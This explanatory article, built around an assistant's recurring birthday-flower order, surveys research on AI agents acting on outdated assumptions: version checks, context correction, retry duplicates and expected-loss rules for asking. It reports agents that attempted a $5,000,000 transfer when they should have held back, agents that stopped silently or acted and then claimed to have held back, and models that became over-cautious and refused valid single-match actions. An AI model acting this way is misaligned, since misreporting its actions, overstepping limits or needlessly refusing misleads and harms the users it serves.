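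The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 a second try at 42 runs it had failed. It passed 6 without a hint, 8 with a correct description of its mistake and 5 with a wrong one. These differences are too small to establish much. Hints about lateness didn't help, probably because an agent that learns it was too late still doesn't know what to do next. The researchers suggest expiry times that software can read. Ordinary code could then fetch a new link before the old one expires.

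When nobody knows how long a value will last, the source can number its versions instead. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system for teams of coding agents that share files. Each file has a counter that goes up with every edit. When an agent tries to save a change, STORM checks whether any file the agent has read now has a higher number. If so, it rejects the change and returns the current text with a summary of the differences. The design follows a 1981 database method by Kung and Robinson, which lets everyone work freely and checks for conflicts only when they write.

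On a set of programming projects, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of tests with STORM, compared with 65.4% when they only had instructions to avoid interfering with each other and 63.8% when each worked in a separate copy. STORM's agents also left notes for each other in the code, so the version check may not explain all of the improvement.

The web has had a similar mechanism since 1999, according to *S-Bus* (2026). A program sends its change together with a tag for the version it read, and the server refuses the change if the tag is out of date. In this *conditional write*, the check and the change happen as one step, so no other change can happen between them.

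In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) ran 16 kinds of operation on a database and forced changes between the check and the write. When the software read the record, checked it and then wrote separately, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check at all. No writes were unsafe when the software used conditional writes, which combine the check and the write in a single step.

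A version check can be too strict, though. Suppose the bank updates the account's mailing preferences overnight. The version number goes up, so the check blocks the payment, even though paying is as safe as before. In the study, the version check blocked the action after 80% of harmless changes. A check on the conditions for the action itself (for Maya, that the account is open and holds enough money) never blocked it after a harmless change, and was just as safe against the hazards it was designed for. But it can only catch hazards that its conditions cover. The researchers also tried five hazards outside those conditions, and the check missed all five.

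The software should also record the version number, rather than rely on the model to repeat it. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. The wrong number sometimes happened to match the new version, which led to unsafe writes in 14.7% of decisions. This never happened when the software recorded the number.

An agent for Maya could use conditional writes wherever a service accepts them. For example, a florist could accept an order only if the price is still £35, and a bank could allow a charge only if it leaves enough for the rent.

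### Updating what the agent has already read

When an agent is only answering a question or making a plan from something it read an hour ago, there is no write to attach a condition to. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that the software then has to trigger a new reading or notify the agent of the change.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains the code for an online shop. The agent reads a settings file in which free shipping starts at 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. The agent later decides that an order of 60 does not ship free, because its context still contains the old version of the file.

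Their system, Concord, treats everything the agent has read as a copy that may need correcting:

1. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which source it came from, which version, and which part of the source the agent saw.
2. When the source changes, Concord looks up every copy that came from it and checks whether the change affects the part the agent read.
3. If the change is small, Concord corrects the copy in place. If it is large, Concord removes the old text from what the model sees and requires the agent to read the source again.

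In the shop example, the model would see a threshold of 50 the next time it ran, without having to notice anything.

The researchers tested Concord on 40 questions that an agent had to answer from a folder of files. They altered a fact in the files, let the agent read it, and then restored the original. The table shows how many final answers were right.

| Help given after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
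|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the old and new text, which the agent had to use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The records for GLM 5.2 show that the alert did little because, more than half the time, the agent didn't reread the file afterward. It was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't.

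Making the agent compare the old and new text worked better but took more steps. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than that method and 9% fewer than giving the agent no help.

The perfect scores come from a narrow test. Concord detected only edits made through one editing tool, so it would have missed changes made by any other program. The answers were also real facts from a public question set, so the models may have known some of them without reading the files. That could partly explain why agents with no help still got 15 to 24 right.

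For standing instructions, Concord's main limitation is that it doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions the agent based on the old text. If Maya's assistant read in April that the account was open and wrote "charge the flowers to the shared account" in its plan, Concord could correct the note about the account but leave the plan unchanged.

### Reminding an agent or showing it the value

Concord replaced the old value automatically. Telling the agent to check for itself takes less work. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated workplace. They first verified that each change happened as intended and that each task remained solvable.

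In the clinic task, an agent had to use email, a calendar and a booking site to choose and confirm an appointment. The site first showed one location for the session. After the agent saw it, the software changed the location without notice. The agent could return to the original page at any time, within a limit of 48 actions.

Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions. In the first, the confirmation page contained nothing extra. In the second, it included a reminder to verify the session, with a link to the page. In the third, it also included the current location.

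In the insurance task, the agent had to approve the amount claimed minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit. The limit changed after the agent had read the policy. The agent handled ten claims twice, once with no help and once with the current policy shown before approval. Even when shown the current policy, it still had to work out the payment.

| Task and model | No help | Reminder and link | Current information shown |
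|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

The clinic result is strong despite the small sample. Thirteen bookings failed with the reminder and succeeded when the agent saw the location, none did the reverse, and three had the same result both times. If showing the location made no difference, each of those thirteen would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance of all thirteen going the same way is 2 × (1/2)^13, or about 0.0002. After correction for the paper's twelve tests, it is still 0.003.

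The reminder may not have helped at all, since a difference of two bookings could easily be luck. Opus 5 followed the link in only 1 of 16 runs. Showing the location also saved the agent some navigation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the value.

The evidence for Sonnet 5 is weaker. Eight claims improved and none got worse, which would have a probability of about 0.008 if the policy display made no difference. The same correction raises that figure to 0.08. The uncorrected figure still deserves some weight, because the researchers planned this comparison in advance and chose the full set of twelve tests only afterwards. Gemini improved on five claims, which has a probability of 0.06 even before correction.

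Opus 5's score of ten out of ten doesn't show that it always checks, because an agent that failed a quarter of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every eighteen sets of ten. Kadu and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, in two invented applications, and they warn against using the results to rank the models.

With no help, Opus 5 asked for the policy again after the change in all ten insurance runs, but it never got a clinic booking right. The insurance instructions may have prompted it to check by mentioning the policy in force at approval, wording that the clinic instructions lacked. If so, Maya might get better results from "pay from the shared account if it is still open that day" than from a general reminder to verify things, though nobody appears to have tested this.

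Where software can read the source, showing the agent the current value is better than giving it a reminder. A reminder works only if the agent acts on it, and Opus 5 in the clinic task and GLM 5.2 with its alerts usually didn't. Cheng and colleagues' general reminder about elapsed time also did little for most models. However, a developer can add a reminder without knowing which value will matter. For a standing instruction, the developer can learn this from the list of assumptions.

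### When the old value stays in view

Showing an agent the current value may not be enough if the old one stays beside it. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) asked agents to cross a frozen lake, represented by a grid of 64 squares, without stepping into a hole. Each agent had notes on whether each square was safe. The researchers then changed about 14% of the squares. The agents could see the whole current grid at every step, so they never had to rely on the notes.

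| Model | Died with unchecked notes | Died with no notes | Died with notes checked against the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, died more than twice as often with the old notes as with none. Its fatal runs lasted an average of 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for its successful runs, which suggests that it followed the notes straight into visible holes. The newer models did better, but none was safer with unchecked notes.

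This is a good argument for removing or correcting old values before the model runs, as Concord does. It doesn't show that agents should go without memory, because the current grid contained everything this agent needed, while Maya's assistant can't see Ruth's current address.

The number of notes the agent reviewed at once also mattered. GPT-4o still died in 66.0% of runs when it reviewed all 64 notes at once, compared with the 31.6% shown in the table when it reviewed ten at a time.

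A check also fails if the model can't read the source properly. GLM-5.1 was good at spotting outdated notes when the grid was text. When the grid was a picture, the model marked as outdated 4.5% of the "safe" notes about squares that had become holes, and 5.0% of those about squares that were still safe. It gave fluent reasons for these judgements, although the picture seemed to have almost no influence on them.

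Agents can also persist with an old plan after encountering signs that it no longer works. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 227 tasks in which something changes partway through, such as the price of the flight an agent is about to buy. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 35.4%. Even with eight attempts per task, no model they tested completed half of the tasks.

A dominant failure was what the researchers call "stale-state execution", in which the agent kept calling the same tools with similar inputs instead of checking the current situation. One agent kept retrying a route after it had become blocked. Others noticed an error but misread it, for example by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. Some successfully changed the plan but didn't check whether the new one met the whole request.

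With Maya's account closed, the assistant might submit the same charge five times, decide the bank's website is down, or charge another card without asking. An error message is often the first sign that an assumption no longer holds, so the agent should read the source again before retrying.

### Checking before trying again

Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether its action worked. Suppose the florist's website stops responding just after the assistant submits the order. The assistant should send the order again if it never arrived, but if only the confirmation was lost, sending it again would leave Ruth with two bouquets.

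In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested software that checks whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it. When simulated faults were frequent, an agent that retried without checking caused duplicates in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on another. With the check, both figures fell to 20%. The study was small, with one model and 25 runs per setting. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and never retried did at least as well as one that checked and then retried, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking.

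Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran a much larger test, with 25,930 episodes and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest six models almost always checked before retrying. They caused duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve the second case. Suppose the assistant finds no order on the florist's list. The request may have vanished or be stuck in a queue, and the list looks the same either way. If the assistant would reorder after an hour when the request has vanished, it will also reorder after an hour when the request is only delayed. If the original then arrives after two hours, Ruth gets two bouquets. Waiting before reordering is safe only if there is a known limit on how late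 a request can arrive.

A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to an order and reuses when it retries, so that the florist's software treats the second request as a repeat of the first. When every service in the test accepted these keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt.

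Agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check. In cases where the action had taken effect or was about to, the stronger models asked a human 87% of the time and caused duplicates 13% of the time if they couldn't check. When they could consult a reliable, up-to-date list, they caused duplicates 28% of the time, because they relied on the list even though it couldn't show a request still on its way.

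### Facts with no database

Maya's assistant could make the same mistake before it acts. After the breakup, the bank's system still shows an open account, so the check passes. The assistant may then be less likely to ask about the partner's permission, which the bank doesn't record.

Other checks are inconclusive. Suppose the assistant rings Ruth to confirm her address and nobody answers. She may have moved or died, or she may just be away from the phone. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) proposes a sensible rule for robots. If a robot fails several times to find an object where it last saw it, it stops navigating by that memory but keeps it, because the object may still be there but hidden from view. The assistant could likewise stop relying on Ruth's address without recording that she has moved.

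Checks also take time. A conditional write takes very little, about 0.2 milliseconds or less in Zheng and colleagues' database, but a check the model carries out itself takes extra steps and tokens. When requests were delayed, waiting an hour before retrying still left duplicates in 16% of Li's episodes, and few people want to wait an hour for each order. Whether a check is worth the time and tokens depends on the harm it could prevent.

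The closest the assistant can come to checking the source about a breakup is to message Maya. That takes her time as well as the assistant's, and she may not reply before the florist stops taking orders for the day.

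## Choosing whether to act, re-check, ask or hold back

On the morning of 14 May, Maya's assistant can order the flowers, look for news of Ruth, message Maya, or leave the order undone. Even messaging Maya has drawbacks. It wastes her time if Ruth is well, and if Ruth died in March, a question about birthday flowers will hurt. The assistant needs a way to compare these drawbacks.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out such a comparison for LookOut, a program that read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, used it to calculate the expected value of each option, and chose the option with the highest value. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked the user between the two, and filled in an appointment above the higher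 one.

LookOut's uncertainty was about what the user wanted. Maya's request is clear, but her assistant can't be sure the facts behind it still hold. The assistant can also re-check a source, and its questions can be painful, so the calculation needs a term for each.

### The expected loss of each option

Let *p* be the chance that an assumption has failed, which an agent can estimate from persistence rates and later clues. Each option then has an expected loss:

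- Acting does harm *H* if the assumption has failed, so the expected loss is *pH*.
- Holding back costs the user the benefit *B* if the assumption still holds, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*.
- Asking always costs *C*, the user's time and attention. If the change is real, the question also causes hurt *G*. The expected loss is *C* + *pG*.
- Re-checking always costs *K*, in time and computing. It reveals a real change with probability *d*. Otherwise the agent acts and does the harm, so the expected loss is *K* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*.

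These formulas suppose that the user gives a true answer in time, and that a re-check never reports a change that hasn't happened.

The figures for the flowers example are invented. One unit is the bother of answering a question, so *C* = 1. Setting *H* = 200 means Maya would rather answer 200 needless questions than have a birthday card for Ruth reach her widower. A missed birthday counts as *B* = 10, and the hurt of being asked about a dead aunt as *G* = 30. The re-check might be a search of Maya's messages and the local death notices, with *K* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.9.

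The table uses the two probabilities worked out earlier for Ruth's death, 2% after a year without news and 67% after the cousin's message.

| Option | Expected loss | *p* = 2% | *p* = 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | *pH* | 4 | 134 |
| Hold back | (1 − *p*)*B* | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Ask | *C* + *pG* | 1.6 | 21.1 |
| Re-check, and act if nothing turns up | *K* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H* | 0.45 | 13.45 |

With no news, the assistant should re-check. After the cousin's message, it should hold back.

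After the message, the agent can do slightly better by re-checking first, dropping the order if it finds a death, and asking Maya only if it finds nothing. The search finds nothing 39.7% of the time, which combines the 33% chance that Ruth is alive with the 6.7% chance that she has died and the search missed it. The expected loss is 0.05 + 0.397 × 1 + 0.067 × 30, or about 2.5, compared with 3.3 for holding back. Most of the saving comes from not asking Maya a painful question when the answer is already in her inbox.

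### Which numbers change the choice

The harm *H* is the hardest number to estimate, but a rough estimate is enough. At 2%, re-checking is the best single option for any *H* between about 3 and 775, with the other figures unchanged. Asking Maya would be worse than re-checking even if answering took her no effort, because the possible hurt alone comes to 0.6.

The quality of the check matters much more. If *d* falls below about 61%, asking becomes better than re-checking at 2%. For many assumptions *d* is close to zero, since no software can look up whether Maya's partner still agrees to the spending. The choice is then between acting, asking and holding back. Setting the losses equal in pairs gives two thresholds like Horvitz's:

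- Act when *p* is below *C* / (*H* − *G*).
- Hold back when *p* is above (*B* − *C*) / (*B* + *G*).
- Ask when *p* is in between.

Suppose that charging the shared account after a breakup does Maya 40 units of harm, and that asking her about the breakup does 5. The assistant should charge the account if the chance of a breakup is below 1/35, or about 3%, hold back if it is above 9/15, or 60%, and ask if it is in between. In this example, the chance of a breakup after a year is 5%, so the assistant should ask.

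When a good check exists, acting without it is worthwhile only if *p* is below *K* / (*dH*). For the possibility that Ruth has died, that limit is about 0.03%, and at a yearly death rate of 2%, *p* reaches it in five days. The assistant should therefore run this check before every order. A fixed limit of 5%, or even 1%, would be far too high.

At 67%, holding back is the best choice mainly because missing a birthday does little harm. If the standing order were for Ruth's medicine and *B* were 300, holding back would lose 99 and the assistant should re-check. Asking would be better than holding back if *G*, the hurt from the question, were below about 3.4, so tactful wording, which the next section discusses, could change the decision.

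Relaxing the formulas' assumptions changes the results somewhat. If the search wrongly reported a death 5% of the time, Ruth would sometimes miss her flowers, and the loss from re-checking at 2% would rise from 0.45 to 0.94, which is still better than asking. A late reply does more harm. If Maya has only an even chance of answering before the florist's deadline, the loss from asking is 3.6 if the assistant goes ahead without a reply and 6.5 if it holds back. Asking a few days earlier avoids most of that loss.

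### A stricter standard

The expected-loss rule lets an agent act on an unconfirmed claim if the risk is small enough. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a stricter rule. An agent may act only when every claim behind the act has met at least one of these conditions:

- What the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- The agent has asked the user, who has confirmed the claim or authorised the action anyway.
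- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Suppose a user writes "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." The user is assuming that exactly one reservation matches. If a search returns two, the agent can open the second to check whether it matches, or ask the user which one they mean. Otherwise it may cancel the wrong person's flight.

Zhao and colleagues require an agent to check or ask, however unlikely a problem is. An agent handling Maya's order can't follow this literally, because the list of claims to check never ends. It could instead use the expected-loss rule to pick the claims that matter and apply the stricter standard to those.

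Notifying the user in advance works well for standing instructions. The day before ordering, the assistant could tell Maya what it is about to do and what it is assuming, while she can still stop it. She wouldn't need to reply if all was well, but the notice fails if she doesn't read it. Suppose reading it adds 0.2 to the expected loss and there is an 80% chance that she reads it in time. At *p* = 2%, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.02 × 30 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 200, or 1.6, the same as for a question. The notice is the better choice if the chance that she reads it in time is above 80%.

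Models seldom give such notice on their own. The researchers told 13 models that an action could be undone and gave them a tool to restore the record. Twelve acted despite a sign of a second matching record, and 11 of those 12 told the user about that sign in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Ordinary software should therefore send the notice instead of the model.

### When more care can't help

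Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can achieve by reading. Applied to Maya's order, the proof compares a situation in which Ruth is alive with one in which she has died but no source available to the assistant reflects it. The instruction is the same in both, and any read the assistant is permitted to make returns the same results with the same probabilities.

1. The agent's first move depends only on the text it starts with, so it has the same probabilities in both situations.
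2. If that move is a reading, the possible results also have the same probabilities. The agent then chooses its next move from the same range of texts.
3. This remains true after every further reading, until the agent either acts or asks.

The agent is as likely to order the flowers before asking anything if Ruth is dead as if she is alive. A more capable model has the same limit.

An added precaution, such as a warning about deaths in the prompt or a second model that reviews the order, must therefore also stop as many orders for living aunts as for dead ones. To do better, the agent needs a source it couldn't read before, or an answer from Maya.

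The agent's chance of acting can differ between two situations by at most the *total variation distance* between their readings. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of possible readings. If a search finds 90% of deaths and never reports a false one, the distance is 0.9. An agent that always sends flowers when Ruth is alive will therefore also send them at least 10% of the time when she is dead. This 10% is the 1 − *d* in the formula for re-checking.

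### What agents do with a second record

The researchers tested how the availability of the evidence affects models' behavior. They gave each agent one of 16 instructions like the flight example, a search tool, a tool for opening records, and an action it couldn't undo. They then varied what the search showed and counted how often the agent acted without asking.

| What the search showed | Average of the earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
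|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two matches, and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two matches, and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 36 earlier models, 35 ran the version with the note. The second row is close to the first for every model, as the proof predicts when nothing reveals the other record.

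Progress is clearest in the fourth row. Most earlier models could report the count when asked separately, but 23 of the 36 acted in more than half of their runs. The three newest models opened the second record every time and never acted. More reasoning can produce the same change within one model. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased how often it opened the second record from 8% to 95% and reduced how often it acted from 95% to 3%.

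The newest models' caution with the note has a drawback. They acted about as rarely when there was only one record as when there was more than one, because the note was the same in both cases. A vague warning that something may have changed could make Maya's assistant ask every year. A specific sign of change lets it ask only when there is a reason.

When the earlier models were given a general instruction not to choose for the user if several records fitted or a record contradicted the user, the average rate of acting after a count of two fell from 54% to 9%. But only 7 of the 36 models became properly selective. Another 16 became so reluctant that they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when a single record matched.

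Stating an assumption worked better in a second set of tasks, where models made fewer mistakes both in acting and in holding back. For example, a user asked an agent to delete a folder whose record showed one item, and either said the folder was empty or didn't mention its contents. Among 27 models that reliably acted when the claim was true, the folder was deleted in 67% of runs when the user didn't mention its contents and 28% when the user said it was empty. When the folder really was empty, saying so raised deletions from 83% to 95%.

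This supports writing the assumptions into a standing instruction, though the agent still needs something to check them against. Whether stating an assumption helps also depends on what it claims. Adding "There is only one" to the flight request raised the rate of wrong actions after a count of two from 65% to 78% among 18 models, which mostly accepted the user's claim.

### A question has to separate the possibilities

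The researchers then used tau-bench, an existing test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 retail tasks. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first match.

When the other customer came first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. The two newest models in this test did so in about a fifth. They would have opened the second record if the tool had shown that it existed.

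Listing every match cut wrong-account changes to about 5%, but it exposed the other customer's details. A better tool required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. This ruled out wrong-account changes for users who knew their street and told the truth, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks for them, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

Asking helped only when the answer could identify the right account. The two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed answers that couldn't identify the right customer, and none followed an answer that did. Maya's assistant could have the same problem if it asks "Shall I place the usual order?" and Maya taps yes while thinking about her mother's flowers. Her answer gives the assistant permission but no information about Ruth.

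These experiments concern two records that exist at the same time, so their rates don't measure how often agents miss a death or a breakup. The proof still applies to those cases, because it covers any two situations that an agent can't tell apart.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent that asks or stops every time would also avoid harm, so a fair test has to penalise needless caution. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, did this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other version means it should refuse or ask. For example, an agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 draft. In the changed version, the registry lists a 2025 draft as approved.

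An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly more often (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus), while Opus was better at stopping (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini).

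Conflicting evidence, the category closest to stale context, was the hardest, with an average score of 28% and no model above 40%. In the tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result.

*H* also had little effect on the models' decisions. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of tasks that only produced a report. The expected-loss rule would make an agent much more careful before sending an email than before producing a report. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 in tasks where they should have held back, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

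In 17.8% of the tasks where the agent should have stopped, it left the action undone but never told the user it had declined. This is safer than acting, but Maya would find out that Ruth got no flowers only when Ruth mentioned it. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then said it had held back.

Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and used a language model to grade the replies. The newest models in the record tests are probably better at stopping than the 17 in this study. Still, the weak response to higher stakes is a good reason to have ordinary code require confirmation before an agent makes a payment or messages another person.

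### Asking the model how sure it is

The expected-loss rule needs a value for *p*, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model for a confidence score. But a single score combines different kinds of doubt. A shopping agent may be unsure because many products look alike or because the user never said which colour they wanted, and it should ask the user only in the second case.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report at each step their confidence in the next action and a score for how incomplete the user's request seemed, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). If the incompleteness score was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification. The tests used shopping tasks and simulated household chores, with details missing from half the requests.

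Across five models, the average F1 score for asking at the right times was 0.68 on the chores, 73% higher than with a single confidence number and 36% higher than when the agent could also see its earlier confidence reports. On the shopping tasks, the average was only about 0.46. Average task success across all five of the study's benchmarks was 27.0%, slightly below the 28.6% with a single confidence number and the 27.8% when the agent could also see its earlier reports, though differences this small could easily be due to chance.

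The right threshold differed greatly between models. On the chores, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 0.72 to 0.88. The same change cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 questioned from 48% to 4%. A developer who copies a threshold from one model to another could make a cautious agent act on incomplete requests without asking.

GPT-5.1's stated confidence was also well above its actual success rate on all five benchmarks. An agent shouldn't use stated confidence like this directly as *p*. Persistence rates and dated evidence are a better starting point, even if they are rough.

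An agent could not detect Ruth's death from either of Matsnev's numbers, because "Send Ruth flowers on 14 May" is a complete request and the agent can be certain how to carry it out. A developer would need to add a third number for the chance that something the request assumes is no longer true, and test it separately.

### How often to ask

The assistant has good reasons to ask often. Only Maya knows most of what her order depends on, models are overconfident, and reading more can't replace a missing source. In the example, one wrong order does as much harm as 200 questions. An answer also stays useful for a while. Once Maya has confirmed Ruth's address, the assistant can use it for the Christmas card too.

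The main objection is that people stop reading the questions. At *p* = 2%, 49 of every 50 questions reveal no change, so users learn to approve without looking. This *approval fatigue* worried the Meta executives in Axios' report on Muse. *C* + *pG* assumes that the user gives an accurate answer, and that assumption fails when users approve without looking.

Suppose Maya approves a fraction *f* of requests without reading them. The question can't hurt her when she doesn't read it, but it can't prevent the harm either. The expected loss becomes

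*C* + *p*(1 − *f*)*G* + *pfH*

With the figures for the flowers, asking loses 1.6 + 3.4*f*. Acting without asking loses 4, so asking is worse if *f* is above about 70%. The assistant would also have a record of her approval, which could make it more confident in a false fact. Each needless question probably also raises *f* for later ones, an effect the simple rule leaves out.

People also care when and how an agent involves them. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people scenarios in which an agent offered unrequested help. The participants often rejected help that competed with their current work, and preferred to receive it later if nothing was urgent. Their trust also fell sharply after the agent once showed more or less independence than they wanted, even though its work was correct, and returning to the right level didn't necessarily restore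 it. The study didn't measure whether people approve requests without thinking, and a scenario is easier to judge calmly than a real interruption.

An agent is therefore right to act on defaults for most routine actions, provided that it runs quick checks first and asks only when it has serious doubts. A funeral in the calendar is a much better reason to ask about Ruth than the fact that it's 14 May again. The assistant can combine several assumptions that only Maya can confirm into one message and send it on a quiet evening the week before. It can also fill in the florist's form beforehand, so that a late reply is less likely to miss the deadline.

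Users differ in how much they mind being asked, so a developer can let them choose how often the agent asks. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two thresholds. The program also waited before offering help, and waited longer after longer emails because people needed time to read them. For an agent that spends money or contacts grieving relatives, the developer should still set a minimum level of care, since a user who lowers the thresholds on a busy day is unlikely to be considering that someone may have died.

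### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. That version adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what people want.

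*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT should check with the user about requests they might not endorse on reflection. The model should also follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and offer safer alternatives where needed. The rule about checking is the most relevant to Maya's flowers because, if she thought about it, she would plainly not endorse a birthday order for someone who has died.

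OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". So an assistant that suspects Ruth has died shouldn't quietly cancel the order for good. It can hold back for now, but it has to tell Maya and let her decide. This approach agrees with the expected-loss rule at 67% and rules out the silent halts in AgentAbstain.

OpenAI's emphasis has shifted over the past year. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to identify actions that were sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. Neither passage mentions facts that used to be true. In the current version, controlling and communicating side effects has become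 a rule that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although he reports that Claude Opus thought it made little practical difference. He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. An agent facing a 5% chance of a breakup is one of those cases, and the developer still has to choose the threshold.

Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in OpenAI's published compliance tests, but those tests covered only text conversations, not agents, so they provide no evidence about whether a model would stop an outdated order.

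Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on principles and rules of action. When an instruction is outdated, Anthropic's approach leaves more to Claude's judgement about what would be good for Maya. This difference didn't show in the tests with a counted second record, where Claude Opus 5.5 and both of the newest GPT models looked at the other record and never acted without asking.

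## Responding to a death, breakup, job loss or closed account

After the cousin's message about the garden, the expected-loss rule favours holding back Ruth's flowers. The assistant still has to decide what to tell Maya and what to do about everything else it handles for her. If Maya also pays the heating bill for Ruth's house, for example, freezing every payment connected with Ruth could leave Ruth's widower without heating.

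| Change | Hold or stop | Keep going | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth has died | Birthday flowers, reminders to ring her | Bills Maya pays for the house where Ruth's husband lives | Maya or Ruth's husband |
| Maya and her partner have separated | Presents from the shared account, anniversary reminders | Rent, insurance, the dog's medicine | Maya for the separation, her partner for consent to the spending |
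| Maya has lost her job | Optional purchases, the commuter pass, any use of her employer's systems | Rent, prescriptions, health insurance, tax deadlines | Maya |
| The shared account has closed | Every charge to that account | Essential bills, from an account Maya chooses | The bank |

If the assistant can't tell whether to stop a recurring order or payment, it can consider who would suffer if stopping were a mistake. A missed bouquet disappoints someone for a day, but a lapsed insurance policy or a missed prescription can do lasting harm. Essential payments should continue until Maya decides otherwise.

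### Asking about Ruth

It would be hurtful for the agent to ask Maya, "Has your aunt Ruth died? I need to know before I send her birthday flowers." The question would frighten Maya if Ruth is well, and if Ruth has died, Maya would have to type out the news for a computer program.

The agent could ask more tactfully, "Ruth's flowers and birthday card are due to go to 12 Mill Lane on 14 May, paid for from the shared account. Should I send them, change something, or leave them out this year?" Maya can stop the order without explaining why. She can also see the card, address and account and correct any that are wrong, which "Shall I place the usual order?" wouldn't let her do.

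A grieving person can choose "Leave them out this year" more easily than "cancel", because the decision isn't permanent. Meyer's proposal for Year in Review similarly let people decline and choose whether Facebook should ask again.

But even the tactful question mentions Ruth and her birthday. When the assistant has strong evidence of a death, a neutral notice is kinder: "The 14 May order has not been placed. Reply if you would like me to send it." The notice is accurate whether Ruth has died, the florist has closed or the card has expired. It also reveals little to anyone who glances at Maya's phone.

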